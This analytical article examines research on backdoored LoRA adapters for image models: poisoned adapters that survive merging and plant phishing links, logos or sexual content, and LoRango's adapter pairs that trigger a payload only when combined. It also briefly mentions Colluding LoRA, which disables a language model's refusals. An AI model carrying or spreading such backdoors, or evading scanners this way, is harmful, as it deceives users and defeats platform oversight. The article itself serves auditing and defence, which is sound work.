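The poisoned adapter's lower strength in the merge could explain the whole drop in the phishing backdoor's success, without any interference from the benign adapter. Chen and colleagues give only the ratio of the two weights. If the weights always added up to 2, a ratio of 1 : 1.5 would mean a strength of 0.8 for the poisoned oil-paint adapter and 1.2 for the benign one. Alone at 0.8, the poisoned adapter produced the link in 72 percent of triggered images, about as often as in the merge. Lower strength would not fully explain the result for the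 sexual payload, which appeared in 72 percent of images when the adapter ran alone at 0.8 but in 46 percent after the merge.

Strength also determines whether a merge removes the link altogether. When the team ran this adapter and three other phishing adapters at half strength, each on its own, the link never appeared. Some users average two adapters instead of adding them, which halves each one's strength, so averaging would probably disable the link. It would not reliably remove the logo, which often still appears at half strength.

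### The claim of more than five remixes

Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract nearly 100 percent success even when users have remixed the adapter "more than 5 times". They tested this on Civitai by merging a poisoned adapter with a benign one, then repeatedly merging the result with another benign adapter. The published results stop at five merges, and the logo and the link appeared in every triggered image at each reported stage. With 100 images per setting, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 97 percent.

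The chain may have had only four merges. Chen and colleagues name five adapters in it, including the two styles that carried the logo and the link in their other Civitai tests. If one of those two styles was also the poisoned adapter in this chain, only four adapters were left to merge with it.

A more important question is how much of the poisoned adapter remained at the end. Averaging two files halves the strength of each, so after five rounds of averaging the original would have a strength of

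(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

or about 3 percent. The link could hardly have survived that, since it had already disappeared at 50 percent. The team describes the merges as having equal ratios, which presumably means that each adapter kept roughly its full strength. The experiment therefore suggests that the backdoor tolerates the presence of several other adapters. It does not show that the backdoor survives repeated dilution.

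Chen and colleagues also suggest that remixing can make the logo backdoor stealthier, because its accidental activation rate was 7 and 14 percent at the first two stages tested and zero at the last two. But in another Civitai test, changing only the sampler (the procedure that removes the noise) moved this rate between 8 and 24 percent. The added style adapters may also have changed the clothes in the pictures, so the zeros are weak evidence that remixing generally makes backdoors stealthier.

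Users also combine adapters with other base models. The team trained its adapters to keep working when the surrounding weights change. The logo and link adapters still worked in 83 to 100 percent of triggered images on seven community models other than DreamShaper, so switching to another compatible base model does not reliably disable such a backdoor.

### What a merged file no longer shows

Each number in a merged adapter is a sum, and different adapters could produce the same sum, just as 7 could be 3 + 4 or 2 + 5. The merged adapter's page names the original adapters only if the uploader lists them, and the uploader may not know them all, since one of the files may itself have been a merge.

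According to Chen and colleagues, users often upload successful merges as new resources. Someone can therefore unknowingly spread a backdoor under a new name. The merged file also has a new hash, so blocking the original's hash does not block the merge. If the site removes the original after a complaint, the merged copies stay online, and their users have no obvious way to learn that the complaint also applies to their files.

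Chen and colleagues call for platforms to track the origins of remixed models. Merging software could write the hash of each original into the new file, but an uploader can delete such a record as easily as other metadata. A site that performed the merge itself could keep a more reliable record.

An inspector who suspects that a particular adapter was part of a merge can compare its weight changes with the merged ones. Adapters contain millions of numbers, and two unrelated ones should have little in common. If the merged changes closely match a fixed multiple of the suspected adapter's changes, that adapter is probably one of the originals. The comparison only works if the inspector has a copy of the suspected adapter.

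An ordinary backdoor in a merged file still has a trigger, so a word-by-word scan could in principle find it. But the merged file also responds to the other adapters' activation words, and strong responses to those could push the trigger down the list of candidates.

### Two adapters that are a backdoor only together

*LoRango*, from September 2026, describes a pair of adapters that each do their advertised job and seem harmless alone. When a user loads both, the model draws something the user did not request. The prompt needs no special word because loading the adapters together is the trigger. Roughly, one adapter slightly changes the model's internal signals, and the other reacts to that change.

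The table shows how often the payload appeared. Each figure for a backdoored adapter or pair comes from 3,000 images judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Adapters loaded | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Benign version of either adapter | 0% | 0% |
| One backdoored adapter alone | 3.8% or 4.6% | 2.8% or 3.4% |
| Both backdoored adapters | 97.9% | 98.7% |

File size would not reveal the backdoor, since each adapter had only about 10 percent more parameters than its benign version. The payload also depends on combining an adapter with its matching partner. When the team built four pairs and combined adapters from different pairs, only 6 of 1,200 images showed a payload. With eight pairs, none of 5,600 did.

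The matched pairs also worked when four unrelated adapters were loaded with them, with success rates of 95 to 99 percent for three kinds of payload and 87 percent for a change of style. On RealVisXL, a community version of SDXL, the pairs worked in 95 to 100 percent of images without retraining.

There is much less evidence for newer models. The team reports 95 percent success on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80 percent on Flux, but each figure comes from 20 images, so the true rate on Flux could plausibly be between 56 and 94 percent.

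The attack works only if someone uses both adapters together, which is unlikely by chance on a large site. An attacker would probably have to recommend using them together, for instance as a character and a matching style. Anyone who followed the advice would get the payload in nearly every picture and would soon notice. But they might mistake it for an ordinary conflict between adapters, especially if the payload only distorted the scene.

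*LoRango* also mentions Colluding LoRA, a counterpart for language models. It uses adapters that seem harmless separately but stop a model from refusing requests when combined.

### What auditors would have to check

A vocabulary scan such as TokenScanner cannot find a trigger word in such a pair, even by scanning the sum of both adapters, because the payload does not depend on one. Prompt screens that look for one suspicious word have the same problem. Comparing the finished picture with the prompt looks more promising, since an unrequested object would keep appearing regardless of the prompt.

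*LoRango* reports no test of a weight scanner on its pairs, and the TokenScanner experiments did not include such pairs, so neither work shows how well existing scanners would detect them.

An auditor can test a pair by generating pictures from the same prompt and starting noise with neither adapter, with each one alone, and with both. *LoRango* defines the effect of the combination as

I = y(both) − y(first) − y(second) + y(neither)

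where y is a numerical description of the picture. If the two effects simply add up, I is zero. Harmless adapters interact too, so an auditor would first need to know how large I usually is.

The main obstacle is the number of pairs. A collection of n adapters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 adapters make 499,500. The table is based on generating one picture per pair, with both adapters applied, on a graphics processor that produces one picture per second.

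| Adapters | Pairs | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5.8 days |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 4,999,950,000 | 158 years |

One picture per pair could be enough for a first pass, because the payload appears in about 98 percent of the pictures a backdoored pair makes. But testing pairs would miss a backdoor that needs three adapters, and 1,000 adapters make more than 166 million groups of three.

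Testing adapters one at a time may take less computing than it seems. If an adapter shows its payload in 2.8 percent of pictures without its partner, 100 pictures have a 94 percent chance of including at least one with the payload. Generating 100 pictures for each of 1,000 adapters would take about 28 hours on one processor, but the tester would still have to recognise the payload. The rate may also be lower than 2.8 percent, since mismatched pairs showed a payload in only 0.5 percent of pictures. It would be strange for an adapter to show its payload less often with the wrong partner than alone, so the two experiments may have counted payloads differently.

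A platform could also begin with the pairs that people use. Uploaders recommend some of these, and a site with its own image generator receives the full list of adapters whenever a user loads several.
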